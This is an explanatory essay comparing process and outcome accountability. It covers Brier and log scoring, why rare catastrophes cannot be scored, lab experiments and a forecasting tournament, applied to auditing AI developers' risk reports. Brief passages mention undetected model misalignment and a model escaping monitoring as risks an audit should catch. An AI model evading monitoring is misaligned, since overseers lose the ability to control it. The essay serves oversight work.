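# Process accountability and outcome accountability for judging risk estimates

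## Answering for reasoning and answering for results

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to someone who can impose consequences for them. Psychologists and organization theorists distinguish two kinds. Under process accountability, evaluators consider only how someone reached a judgment, while under outcome accountability they consider only how accurate or successful it proved. People who run schools, hospitals and intelligence agencies have long argued over which to use. The choice now also matters for companies that develop advanced AI, some of which publish estimates of the risk that their systems will cause a catastrophe. Events will almost never show whether such an estimate was right, so one proposal is to audit the analysis behind it instead of scoring its accuracy.

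### Forms of accountability

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, written about the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI developer, the forum might be a regulator or an outside reviewer, but not a reader who can do nothing about a bad risk estimate.

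The case for process accountability is partly about fairness. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) explains that employees control their methods but often not their results, so a manager who pays for results may simply be rewarding luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people who answer only for their methods will follow accepted practice and use it as an excuse when they fail. People who answer for results have a reason to look for better methods, but they also have a reason to cheat. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year, shifted the dates of shipments to produce the rises. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that managers of forecasters could do much the same by adding easy questions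 to the forecasters' list.

Hybrid accountability means evaluating people on both process and outcome, with stated weights. Patil and colleagues say that most real systems are hybrids of some kind. A bank may reward traders for their returns and still dismiss one who made large profits by breaking risk limits.

Process accountability ranges from rules that fix every step of the work, as on an assembly line, to an evaluator who asks for reasons without hinting at what a good reason would look like. Professional standards lie in between. In 2007 the US Director of National Intelligence set eight standards for analysts, which Tetlock and Mellers reproduce. These standards include describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumption and considering alternative explanations. Only the eighth is to make accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes difficult to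 establish.

Where a system falls on this range affects how people respond to it. People have to prepare for any objection if they do not know what the evaluator wants, but can write to the checklist if they have seen it. Most laboratory experiments on process accountability have used the loose form, as Patil and colleagues point out, whereas organizations usually have settled ideas of good procedure and teach them to newcomers. An auditor who publishes detailed criteria in advance is therefore creating a rather different system from the ones most experimenters studied.

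### The estimate and the analysis behind it

A developer's risk estimate is the probability, or the verbal level such as "low", that it assigns to a defined harm over a defined period. The risk analysis is the methods, inputs and documented reasoning behind that estimate, and a risk report presents both. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first risk report under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The report covered several categories of catastrophe, and its analysis included both the models' capabilities and the company's measures to contain them.

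Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much reasoning can lie behind a one-word risk estimate. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act on aims their developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and for this claim alone the company offers four supporting arguments, including its experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Further claims concern the safeguards that would limit the harm, and one is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The section then gives an overall assessment of the risk.

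In an audit, people who did not produce a risk analysis examine it against stated criteria. An auditor can accept the estimate and still dispute part of the analysis. For instance, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's warning thresholds.

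Nobody can score a risk estimate of "low" until someone attaches a number to it, because one reader may take it to mean 1% a year and another 0.1%. Suppose developers did state numbers.

### How scoring works

A forecast resolves when events settle whether the forecast event happened. The usual way to score it is the Brier score, which for a single event is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o, the outcome, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Some writers add up the squared errors for "happened" and "did not happen", which doubles the score, and others, including *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), put a minus sign in front so that higher is better. Neither convention changes who beats whom.

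The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he or she believes. The proof is short. Suppose someone believes the probability is p and reports f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term, (f − p)², is zero when the report f equals the belief p and positive otherwise, so any misreport worsens the score on average.

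Many reasonable-looking scoring rules don't give people their best expected score for reporting what they believe. One such rule uses the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Saying 0% instead lowers the expected score to 0.3. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is less likely than not gets the best expected score by forecasting 0%.

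The way people attach rewards to a proper scoring rule can also undo its incentive for honesty. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes leading a football forecasting tournament at the University of York with a few matches to go. To protect his lead, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. In a winner-takes-all contest, players just behind the leader are tempted to exaggerate their probabilities. MacKay argues that to encourage honest numbers, a bonus has to be proportional to the score and must not depend on passing a threshold.

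### Why scoring fails for rare catastrophes

Two developers estimate the chance that their systems will cause a catastrophe in the coming year, one at 1% and the other at 0.1%. In this example, the true risk is the same for both. The table gives their Brier scores and those of a third developer that says catastrophe is impossible.

| Stated annual risk | Score after a quiet year | Score after a catastrophe | Expected score if the true risk is 1% |
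|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.009900 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.9980 | 0.009981 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.010000 |

After a year without a catastrophe, the lower estimate scores better, even if the true risk was 1%. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where anyone can be right about a summer day by always predicting no rain. The scoring rule is still proper, as the last column shows, since a developer that believes the risk is 1% does best on average by saying 1%. But its average advantage over the developer that said 0.1% is 0.000081 a year, and the lower estimate still scores better in 99 years out of 100, every year except the one with the catastrophe.

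Part of the problem is specific to the Brier score, which depends on absolute differences between probabilities. The absolute difference between 1% and 0.1% is tiny, although one figure is ten times the other. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, note that for an event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true figure. If the true annual risk is 0.1%, a developer that calls catastrophe impossible can expect a better score than one that says 0.3%. *The problem with the Brier score* treats this as a defect that is more striking for rarer events, because people judge small probabilities by their ratios.

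The logarithmic score does better here. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. After a catastrophe, the developer that said 1% gets about −4.6, the one that said 0.1% gets about −6.9, and the one that said zero gets minus infinity. These substantial penalties apply only if the catastrophe happens. In a year without one, the first two developers score about −0.010 and −0.001, so the lower estimate again scores better.

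It takes many quiet years to distinguish an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. A quiet year has probability 0.999 if the risk is 0.1% and 0.99 if it is 1%, so each one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Ten quiet years multiply the odds by about 1.09, and a hundred by about 2.5. It takes about 331 for the evidence to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1. This calculation assumes that the annual risk stays constant and that each year is independent of the last, which is hard to believe of AI systems that change from month to month.

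Earthquake forecasters also face low probabilities, so they collect many observations at once by dividing a region into small cells and scoring a forecast for each. Even so, Serafini and colleagues found the evidence thin. In one of their examples, which had 10,000 cells, one forecast put the chance of an earthquake in each cell at 0.1% and another put it at a third of that. The scores favoured the higher forecast with confidence only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two did. The higher forecast implies ten such cells on average and the lower one three or four, so in a typical trial the scores would favour neither with confidence. A developer has far fewer than 10,000 independent cases on which to test its estimate.

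Scoring forecasts by outcomes may also fail for a global catastrophe, however long the wait, because the catastrophe may leave nobody to reward the forecaster, or may leave the developer past caring about its score. For earthquakes and eruptions, MacKay describes a proper payment scheme in which a forecaster who names a higher probability gives up a little pay in quiet times and loses far less when the disaster comes, but this scheme needs someone to make the payments afterwards. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the general condition that a scoring rule keeps its incentive for honesty only if the value of the reward to the forecaster does not depend on which event occurs. If the catastrophe is removed from the Brier calculation, the only remaining term is (1 − p)f², where p is the probability the developer believes and f is the one it reports. That term is smallest at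 f = 0 whatever the developer believes, so a developer that cared only about its score would always report zero.

### What an audit would have to replace

Where scoring works, it helps forecasters improve their estimates by showing them where they went wrong. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that a single round of feedback can substantially improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. Scoring also gives forecasters a reason to report honestly, because under a proper scoring rule they can expect a worse score if they report anything other than what they believe.

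An audit may improve a risk estimate without exposing a misreport, or do the reverse. Suppose a developer has overlooked a way its model could escape monitoring. An auditor who notices the gap has improved the estimate, even if nobody meant to mislead. Now suppose the developer's staff privately believe the risk is 1%, but write a careful analysis, each step of it defensible, that comes out at 0.1%. An auditor could correct several details and leave the misreport in place. Another auditor, with access to internal messages, might discover that staff believed 1% without knowing whether 1% was right.

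The substitution claim is that auditing the quality of a risk analysis can replace scoring a forecast that never resolves. It depends on six premises:

1. Results are unavailable: no outcome will arrive in time to score the estimate.
2. Answering for process improves people's reasoning, or at least does not harm it.
3. Experts know enough about good risk analysis to prescribe it.
4. Better analysis yields more accurate estimates.
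5. Auditors can tell good analysis from bad.
6. The audit gives the developer reason to report the number it believes.

The arithmetic above supports the premise that results are unavailable, at least for catastrophes. One might still score a developer on related questions that do resolve, such as whether its next model will pass a given test of dangerous capability, and treat the record as a guide to its general judgment. This would help, but perhaps not much, because Tetlock and Mellers report that political forecasters' accuracy in one context has been only weakly related to their accuracy in another. A developer that reports a high risk and then restricts its model may also prevent the harm it warned of, and so look like a bad forecaster.

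The intelligence standards of 2007 show that an institution can write rules for good analysis, but they don't show whether analysts who follow the rules are right more often. The usual way to find out is to compare the forecasts of people who follow the rules with the forecasts of people who do not. Where catastrophes provide no results to check forecasts against, the evidence has to come from fields in which forecasts resolve, and someone has to argue that it carries over. Auditors are in a similar position, because the occurrence or absence of a catastrophe will never show them whether they passed the right analyses.

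The premises about reasoning, prescription and accuracy concern the first job of scoring, which is to improve estimates. Both this job and the second, keeping estimates honest, require auditors who can tell good work from bad. Honesty also requires the sixth premise, which does not follow from the other five, because a developer can reason well, satisfy a competent auditor, and still have reason to prefer a lower number than the one it believes.

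## What laboratory experiments found about the two kinds of accountability

Most of the evidence that process accountability improves people's reasoning comes from laboratory experiments. Participants, usually students, make judgments or decisions in a single session. Some expect to explain how they reached their answers, and others expect the experimenter to look only at the results. In many experiments, the experimenter knows the right answers and can compare the two groups' errors.

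### Strangers' attitudes and sunk costs

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) ran three experiments in which participants judged strangers' attitudes from information about them. According to Patil and colleagues, people in the process group expected an interview about their reasoning, while people in the outcome group could earn a bonus for accuracy. Process accountability led participants to use more of the information, which helped only when the information was relevant to the attitude they were judging. Outcome accountability increased variation in the judgments that was unrelated to the strangers.

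Noise worsens the expected Brier score even for someone who is right on average. Reporting a probability 10 percentage points above or below one's belief adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the expected score under the formula in the previous section, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that answering for results may harm people's judgment because they feel less control over results than over methods, which causes stress. In *Hour of Judgment*, a 2021 doctoral dissertation, Sluga knew of only one study that had measured stress, and in that study stress was about the same under both kinds of accountability. Another suggested explanation was that people who answer for their methods take in more information, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how many items participants looked at before each judgment. Perhaps the process group gave weight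 to more of the information it saw.

People often keep funding a failing project because of sunk costs, the money they have already spent and cannot recover, even though these costs should not affect whether they spend more. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that participants who had to answer for how they made the decision committed less additional money to a failing course of action than participants who had to answer for the decision's outcome.

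This result has not been replicated. It would have been encouraging for auditors of AI developers, which have usually spent a great deal on a model by the time they assess its risks. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with materials and a procedure as close as possible to the original, and found no effect. They also found none in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only their replication and records it as failed.

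### Cues that add up and cues that interact

Psychologists call a piece of information that helps with a judgment a cue. In an elemental task, each cue contributes separately, so people can learn what each one contributes and add up the contributions. For example, a bug's toxicity might be three points for each unit of leg length plus two points for each spot on its back, so that an extra spot adds two points to any bug. In a configural task, the cues interact. If toxicity is leg length multiplied by the number of spots, an extra spot adds five points to a bug whose legs are five units long but nothing to a bug without legs. In this kind of task, people tend to remember bugs they have already seen and judge a new one by its resemblance to them.

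De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga found in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) that process accountability produced more accurate judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks but not in configural ones. Their participants played marketing managers and predicted the popularity of phones for elderly people from features such as colour and shape. After each prediction they saw how popular the phone was, so they could learn from the feedback. People in the process group knew that they would see one of the phones again at the end and have to justify how they could determine its popularity. They would be evaluated only on the quality of that argument, and the outcome group only on accuracy.

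De Langhe and colleagues attribute the result to how people solve the two kinds of task. Having to justify their method encourages people to work out what each cue contributes, which is the right approach when the contributions are added together, but it doesn't improve their memory of past examples. The size of the benefit also depended on participants' analytical intelligence and their tendency to reason things through, so the results for students may not apply to professional risk analysts, who already do a lot of analytical reasoning.

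Later accounts disagree about the results of the configural task. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance there, which would make it the better system for complicated problems. The original paper's abstract says only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to configural tasks, and Sluga reports that the two groups' accuracy was very similar.

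Estimating the risk from an AI model looks more like a configural task. If a catastrophe requires that a model be capable of causing it, be inclined to cause it and get past the developer's safeguards, the analyst has to multiply three probabilities. Raising the chance that the safeguards fail from 10% to 20% doubles the risk, but this is a large increase only if the other two probabilities are high. Process accountability may still help here, because an analyst can write down the multiplication and consider each probability separately, whereas participants in the phone experiments had to learn the pattern from examples. With no past AI catastrophes to remember, the analyst can only work step by step. Process accountability seems to encourage this, though the analyst's formula could still be wrong.

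### Attempts to repeat the results

Researchers outside the original teams had hardly ever repeated an experiment comparing the two kinds of accountability, so Sluga reran the elemental version of the phone task with students at the same Dutch university and advice from one of the original authors. The process group was again more accurate on average, but the difference was only about half as large as before. The result was uncertain enough to be consistent with both the original effect and no effect.

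Detecting an effect half the size with the same reliability takes about four times as many participants. Many experiments in this field may therefore have been too small to detect the effects they tested for, and Sluga recommends substantially larger ones.

Sluga added a version of the task in which two of the phone's four features were unrelated to its popularity. If process accountability makes people take irrelevant information seriously, its advantage should have been smaller in this version, but there was no clear sign that it was.

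Participants also stated how confident they were that each of their later predictions was close to the truth, and Sluga calculated Brier scores for these probabilities. Process accountability did not improve the scores. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found that it did improve probability judgments, but their participants had to answer for the probabilities themselves, while Sluga's had to answer only for their predictions about phones. If that explains the difference, an auditor who asks a developer to justify its capability tests should not expect the final risk estimate to improve unless the auditor also asks for the reasoning behind it.

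Experimenters in Berlin found no benefit from process accountability. In their study, 144 people estimated the toxicity of pictured bugs from their legs, antennae, wings and spots, in a configural task where the cues combined multiplicatively. Participants made 250 practice judgments with feedback. One group had to justify 20 of these judgments clearly enough for another person to arrive at the same estimate, and could not predict when they would be asked. A second group stated how much each feature had contributed to its estimates, and a third did neither.

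All three groups were about equally accurate on 15 new bugs, and the data were more than five times as probable with no difference between the groups as with one. The experimenters had expected that having to justify judgments would make people worse at this task, by pushing them to add up cues when remembering examples would work better. Justification also made no difference in a second experiment, which used an elemental task, where it should have helped.

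The Berlin experiments and those of de Langhe and colleagues made different comparisons, so their results do not quite contradict each other. Everyone in Berlin earned money for accuracy, so those experiments tested whether having to justify one's judgments adds anything for people who already have a stake in the results. De Langhe and colleagues compared having to justify one's judgments with having such a stake. For estimates of catastrophic risk, outcome accountability is unavailable, so the relevant comparison is between process accountability and no accountability for the estimate at all, which neither set of experiments quite made.

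At least one finding from experiments that compare accountability with no accountability has failed to replicate. Vieider reported in 2009 that accountability reduces loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse* (2023), Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible. They found no effect of either in two experiments. They then repeated Vieider's original experiment and again found no effect.

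These replications fit the weaker version of the premise, that answering for process at least does no harm, better than the stronger version. But the experimenters mostly gave participants all the information they needed and asked them to combine it, whereas much of a risk analysis consists of imagining things that nobody has raised.

The few experiments on imagination are less favourable to accountability of any kind. Sluga describes one by Häusser and others in which people generated ideas for product development. Those who were not held accountable produced more unique ideas than those under process accountability, outcome accountability or both, although average creativity ratings were similar. Eskenazi found that process accountability made people worse at remote associates problems, in which the solver looks for a word that connects several others. Sluga's own experiments on puzzles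 that require sudden insight gave mixed results. A developer might therefore benefit from letting its staff list possible routes to catastrophe before anyone has to defend the list.

### When accountability makes people self-critical

Reviewing the experiments up to that time, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought under these conditions:

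- People learn that they will have to justify themselves before they form an opinion.
- They do not know the audience's views.
- The audience wants accuracy.
- It cares about how people reach their judgments more than about which judgments they reach.
- It is reasonably well informed.
- It has a legitimate reason for asking.

Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that accountability almost always affects how people make decisions, but that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" of it make them more self-critical and less prone to bias.

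In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock asked people for their positions on controversial social issues. Participants who knew the views of the person they would have to answer to shifted their stated positions towards those views. Tetlock's explanation is that people want approval and want to avoid mental effort, and agreeing with an audience whose views they know satisfies both motives. Participants who did not know the person's views wrote private notes that showed more complex thinking, with more attention to competing considerations. Complex thinking is not necessarily accurate, and opinions on social issues have no agreed correct answers to check it against.

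The same pressure exists at work. Sluga gives the example of managers who rate their staff and then have to explain the ratings to them. The staff plainly want high ratings, and they often get higher ones than they deserve.

*Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987) measured the accuracy of predictions. Participants read how other people had answered a personality questionnaire and predicted how those people would behave. One group learned before reading the answers that it would have to justify its predictions, a second learned this only after reading them, and a third did not have to justify its predictions to anyone. The first group's predictions were more accurate than those of either other group, and its confidence matched its accuracy better. This is about the best result in the literature for someone who wants to audit risk estimates,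 but it is a single experiment from a field with a poor record of replication.

Another of Tetlock's experiments from 1983 examined the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence one sees first. Accountability reduced this tendency only if people learned they would be accountable before they saw the evidence. It works less well when people have already committed themselves to a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) found that such people put their effort into defending it. A business simulation by Fox and Staw, which Sluga also discusses, suggests that people are most inclined to persist with a failing decision when their audience is sceptical and their own job is insecure. This is a problem for auditing, because most people would want an auditor to be sceptical.

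People who try hard to be accurate can still give weight to irrelevant details. When they predict a student's grades from the hours the student works each week, adding an irrelevant detail such as hair colour tends to weaken the effect of the hours and make the predictions less extreme. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that accountability can make this worse, presumably because people who expect questions are reluctant to ignore anything. Other experimenters have not always found the same, and the irrelevant phone features in Sluga's experiment did not obviously make judgments worse. Still, a long risk report contains many facts that bear only slightly on the final number, and its writers may feel obliged to give weight to each of them.

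Most of these participants were accountable to an experimenter they hardly knew. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) studied how working managers would respond by recruiting staff from several advertising agencies for a simulated meeting about advertisements. The staff first gave private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw market research and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Some expected to have to justify their predictions.

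Research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to like numbers, gave the market research more weight when they had to justify themselves, while creative staff, whose colleagues value personal judgment, gave it less. Accountable staff also became more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. This rise in confidence is the opposite of what Tetlock and Kim found, and it was found in a setting much more like a company. An AI developer's staff also want the good opinion of their colleagues and supervisors, who will read the risk analysis, as will the auditor.

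People who have to give reasons may also choose whatever is easiest to justify. Simonson found in *Choice Based on Reasons* that consumers were more drawn to compromise options when they expected to justify their choices to others. A developer that has to defend a probability might similarly settle on one near the middle of the published estimates, even if its own analysis supports a different figure. Patil and colleagues cite a related result by Slaughter and others on the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Participants who had to justify their procedures showed this effect.

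### Why an audit may not work like the experiments

Patil and colleagues point out that the process group usually had to guess what the evaluator wanted, while the outcome group often knew. The experimenter would compare the outcome group's answers with a standard such as a statistical model's predictions or experts' judgments. The two groups therefore differed in how much they knew about the standard as well as in what they had to answer for. When evaluators make the standard for good procedure clear, people can satisfy them by following accepted practice, even if that practice is poor.

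There is some evidence for this worry. Sluga cites an experiment by Patil and others in which people held to a specific process standard that did not suit the task did worse than people under outcome accountability. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found in 1986 that people held accountable for accuracy were less willing to use a simple rule the experimenters had given them, and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage invention, but it could equally lead people to abandon a good rule. Researchers in public administration have also compared general and specific standards directly, in an online experiment and a classroom experiment, and found only tentative support for the idea that general standards make people work harder at a decision.

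Patil and colleagues also argue that the experimenters were friendlier to the process group. Its members typically expected an interview about how they had made their decisions, which implies that somebody values their thinking. Members of the outcome group often had no interview and were only offered a bonus for doing well. Wording could also matter, since "Help us to understand why you see things as you do" is a friendlier way to ask for reasons than "justify your views". If people think better for someone who respects them, then part of the benefit that psychologists credit to process accountability comes from being treated with respect.

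This explanation is plausible, but Patil and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis. Sluga suggests testing it by showing the instructions from past experiments to a new group of people, asking them how respectful or controlling the instructions sound, and checking whether their answers predict the size of the effects.

Sluga is also less worried about the differences between laboratory and workplace, because organizations can copy an unusual form of accountability if it works well in an experiment. This seems right for friendliness, since auditors can choose how to phrase their questions. Uncertainty about what the evaluator wants is harder to copy, because participants in an experiment meet the evaluator once, while an auditor may examine the same developer every year and publish its opinions each time.

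Most laboratory tasks were stable and left little to chance. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) raises this limitation and addresses it with a forecasting tournament on world events.

### When to announce an audit and how much to reveal

The experiments on timing imply that a developer's staff should know about an audit before they begin the risk analysis. If they learn of it after drafting a report, they are likely to spend their effort defending the draft. Telling them early is easy, but they should also not have formed an opinion yet, which is harder to ensure. By the time a company assesses a finished model, its executives may have announced a release date or said publicly that the model is safe, and the analysts know which conclusion would be convenient.

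Regular audits solve only part of this problem. Staff know well in advance that an audit is coming each year, but they also start each analysis with last year's estimate in front of them. If the company has already defended that estimate to an auditor, staff have a reason to defend it again. One remedy would be to have people who did not work on the previous report make their own estimate before they see the old one.

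An auditor's opinions about method should be separated from its opinions about the answer. A developer can reasonably ask how an auditor will judge its analysis, and nobody can check whether the auditor applied its criteria fairly unless they are published. The drawback is that staff can tailor their analysis to the criteria. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing general standards and withholding its detailed questions until the analysis is complete.

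There is much less reason to tell the developer what risk estimate the auditor expects. Knowing this encourages the developer to move its own estimate toward the auditor's, without necessarily thinking any harder about the risk. But auditors who publish their conclusions cannot keep their views secret for long. Anthropic, for instance, knows that METR agreed in 2026 that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low.

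A developer could instead agree in advance to an audit by someone from a panel of reviewers with differing views, and learn which reviewer only after finishing the analysis. Its staff would then know that they had to justify their estimate, but not to whom, so they would have to prepare both for a reviewer who thinks the number is too low and for one who thinks it is too high. This would only work if the panel contained competent reviewers who really disagreed, and if the developer had no say in which one it got.

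## A ten-month forecasting experiment with process, outcome and hybrid accountability

The closest test of process accountability on real probability forecasts ran from August 2014 to June 2015. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, by Chang, Atanasov, Patil, Mellers and Tetlock, describes the experiment, in which 1,850 people were asked up to 137 questions about world events. The questions included whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before the start of 2015 and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities with written reasons, and could revise them until the question resolved. Unlike in most laboratory experiments, nobody knew the answers in advance, and the forecasters had ten months to improve.

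The experiment took place in the fourth year of a tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Almost all the forecasters had a university degree, and 39% had taken part the year before. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. Teamwork did not significantly change the effects of accountability, so the researchers analysed individuals and teams together.

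### Training and grading

All three groups took the same 90-minute online course. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, search for relevant information, revise forecasts as news arrived, use statistical models where they existed, and review their mistakes. A second part covered politics, such as who holds power and which rules bind an institution. Training of this kind had improved accuracy in experiments from earlier years of the tournament.

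The researchers randomly assigned people to the three groups, and each group learned at the end of the course what it would be accountable for. The researchers told the process group that bad luck on a question could not hurt its scores. For the hybrid group, accuracy and process each counted for half. Process forecasters could decide which guidelines suited a question, so they were accountable to something like professional standards rather than a fixed checklist.

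Each month, members of the process and hybrid groups received a score out of 100 for the quality of their work, regardless of whether their forecasts came true. Half of the score was based on their behaviour. The researchers searched data from the three previous years for habits that correlated with accuracy, and chose four measures for people working alone: how many forecasts they made per question, how many links they put in their written reasons, how often they clicked on news stories, and how many of their own comments they considered especially useful. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had chosen the measures but not what the measures were, so they could not raise their scores just by clicking on more stories.

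The other half came from trained forecasters elsewhere in the tournament, who were not competing with the people they graded. They rated written reasons from one to five for usefulness and for how well the writer had applied the training. On average, about 11 people rated each set of reasons, without seeing the writer's name or probability estimate.

This audit is strange because counting links measures effort more than reasoning, and raters who cannot see the probability cannot check whether it follows from the reasons, as any auditor of a risk report would want to do. That check may be valuable. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade reasons from the tournament together with their probabilities, and a good match between the two was among the best signs of an accurate forecast.

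### Accuracy

The researchers averaged all the forecasts in each group and scored the averages. They used the two-category form of the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the single-event score. It runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

| Accountability | Training | Published score | Single-event score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | 0.277 | 0.139 |
| Hybrid | Yes | 0.297 | 0.149 |
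| Process | Yes | 0.330 | 0.165 |
| Outcome | No | 0.269 | 0.135 |
| Outcome, separate platform | Short version | 0.282 | 0.141 |
| None, separate platform | No | 0.411 | 0.206 |

The process group was significantly less accurate than the outcome and hybrid groups. The outcome group's score was equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 63% on every yes-or-no question, compared with 61% for the hybrid group and 59% for the process group.

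The gap between process and outcome forecasters was smaller when they were scored individually. The typical process forecaster's score was 0.018 worse than the typical outcome forecaster's, a barely statistically significant difference, compared with a gap of 0.053 between the pooled forecasts. When the researchers instead measured the plain distance between forecast and outcome, they found no significant difference between individuals in the two groups. Individual hybrid forecasters did about as well as outcome forecasters on both measures.

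With squared errors, the average score of a group's members equals the score of their pooled forecast plus a measure of how spread out their forecasts are. If process forecasters were only a little worse individually but much worse when pooled, their forecasts must have been closer together. This is only a rough inference because the researchers calculated the individual and pooled gaps in different ways, but it is what we would expect if people graded on the same guidelines came to think alike and make the same mistakes. Several AI developers that satisfy the same auditor might likewise publish similar risk estimates, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the estimates were right.

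Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to work better at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common errors. They expected outcome accountability to work better in the long run, because people who answer for results can drop methods that do not work. In fact, individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, and the outcome group was more accurate on later ones.

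The gap between the pooled forecasts also grew by about 0.04 from each question's opening to its close. The gap grew less over the season, and that growth was only just significant. The researchers found stronger growth when they used plain distance, but that rule rewards exaggeration, so the result is weaker evidence of learning.

Process forecasters earned points for making more forecasts on a question, whether or not the new forecasts moved in the right direction. That might help explain why they fell behind as news came in. Slow feedback is a less convincing explanation for the gap over the season. Process forecasters received only example comments instead of ratings for the first three months, but they fell further behind after the ratings began. They were also somewhat more likely to drop out, which could have affected the comparison in either direction. Among people working alone,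 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group.

### The group that answered for nothing

The group with no accountability scored 0.41, which makes even process accountability look much better than none. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to this group and the three main ones from the same pool. They recruited its members through press coverage of earlier tournaments, with fewer entry requirements, and put them on a separate platform. These forecasters also had no training and no feedback on their methods or results.

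The separate platform had its own outcome group, which scored almost the same as the outcome group in the main experiment, so the new recruits were probably not much worse at forecasting. Training does not seem to explain the gap either, because untrained outcome forecasters in the main experiment were no less accurate than trained ones. But the design does not separate the effect of accountability from the effect of feedback. Also, according to the paper's methods section, accountability on the separate platform was assigned at random, but according to its results section it was not.

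Chang and colleagues estimate that, compared with no accountability, outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. They had to combine a comparison from one platform with a comparison from the other to get this estimate. Process accountability was plausibly better than none, but the experiment did not test this directly.

### Rewarding good practice

With each prediction, forecasters could report which of the ten guidelines they had used, and they reported 1.6 on average. In all three groups, people who reported using more guidelines were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong in each. The process group was the least accurate, even though it had the most reason to follow the guidelines and the researchers say that it and the hybrid group followed them more diligently than the outcome group.

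Each additional guideline was associated with an improvement in accuracy of about 0.04 standard deviations, while being in the process group was associated with a loss of about 0.10. Even if using guidelines directly caused the improvement, a process forecaster would have needed to use two or three more per prediction than an outcome forecaster to be equally accurate.

One explanation is that following the guidelines was partly a sign of being careful. Careful people may look up past cases and also do many other things that make them accurate, in which case rewarding a careless person for looking up past cases will not help much. The reward may also have changed people's motives. In the earlier years, someone who linked to a news story had probably found it useful. Once comments earned points, a forecaster might add a link to make the comment look thorough, and the number of links would be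 a weaker measure of the quality of the thinking.

The results for untrained forecasters further weaken the case for the process score. These forecasters were accountable for outcomes and knew nothing of the course, yet they were as accurate as people who had taken it. The course had helped in earlier years, so calling it useless would be rash, but it made no detectable difference to forecasters accountable for outcomes in the year when the process group's grades depended on it.

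This is a serious problem for anyone writing criteria for risk analysis. Suppose an auditor notices that the best risk reports consider many scenarios, and starts to require many scenarios. Other developers will add scenarios to make their reports look more like the best ones, but their estimates may be no better.

### Persuasive reasons

The raters could revise their own forecasts after reading someone's reasons and credit those reasons for the change. Process forecasters' reasons prompted a revision in 10.6% of viewings, hybrid forecasters' in 9.9%, and outcome forecasters' in 8.2%. Revisions improved the raters' accuracy by about the same amount on average, whichever group had written the reasons. Across all groups, 85% of revisions improved accuracy, although some of these raters might have moved in the right direction anyway as they followed the news.

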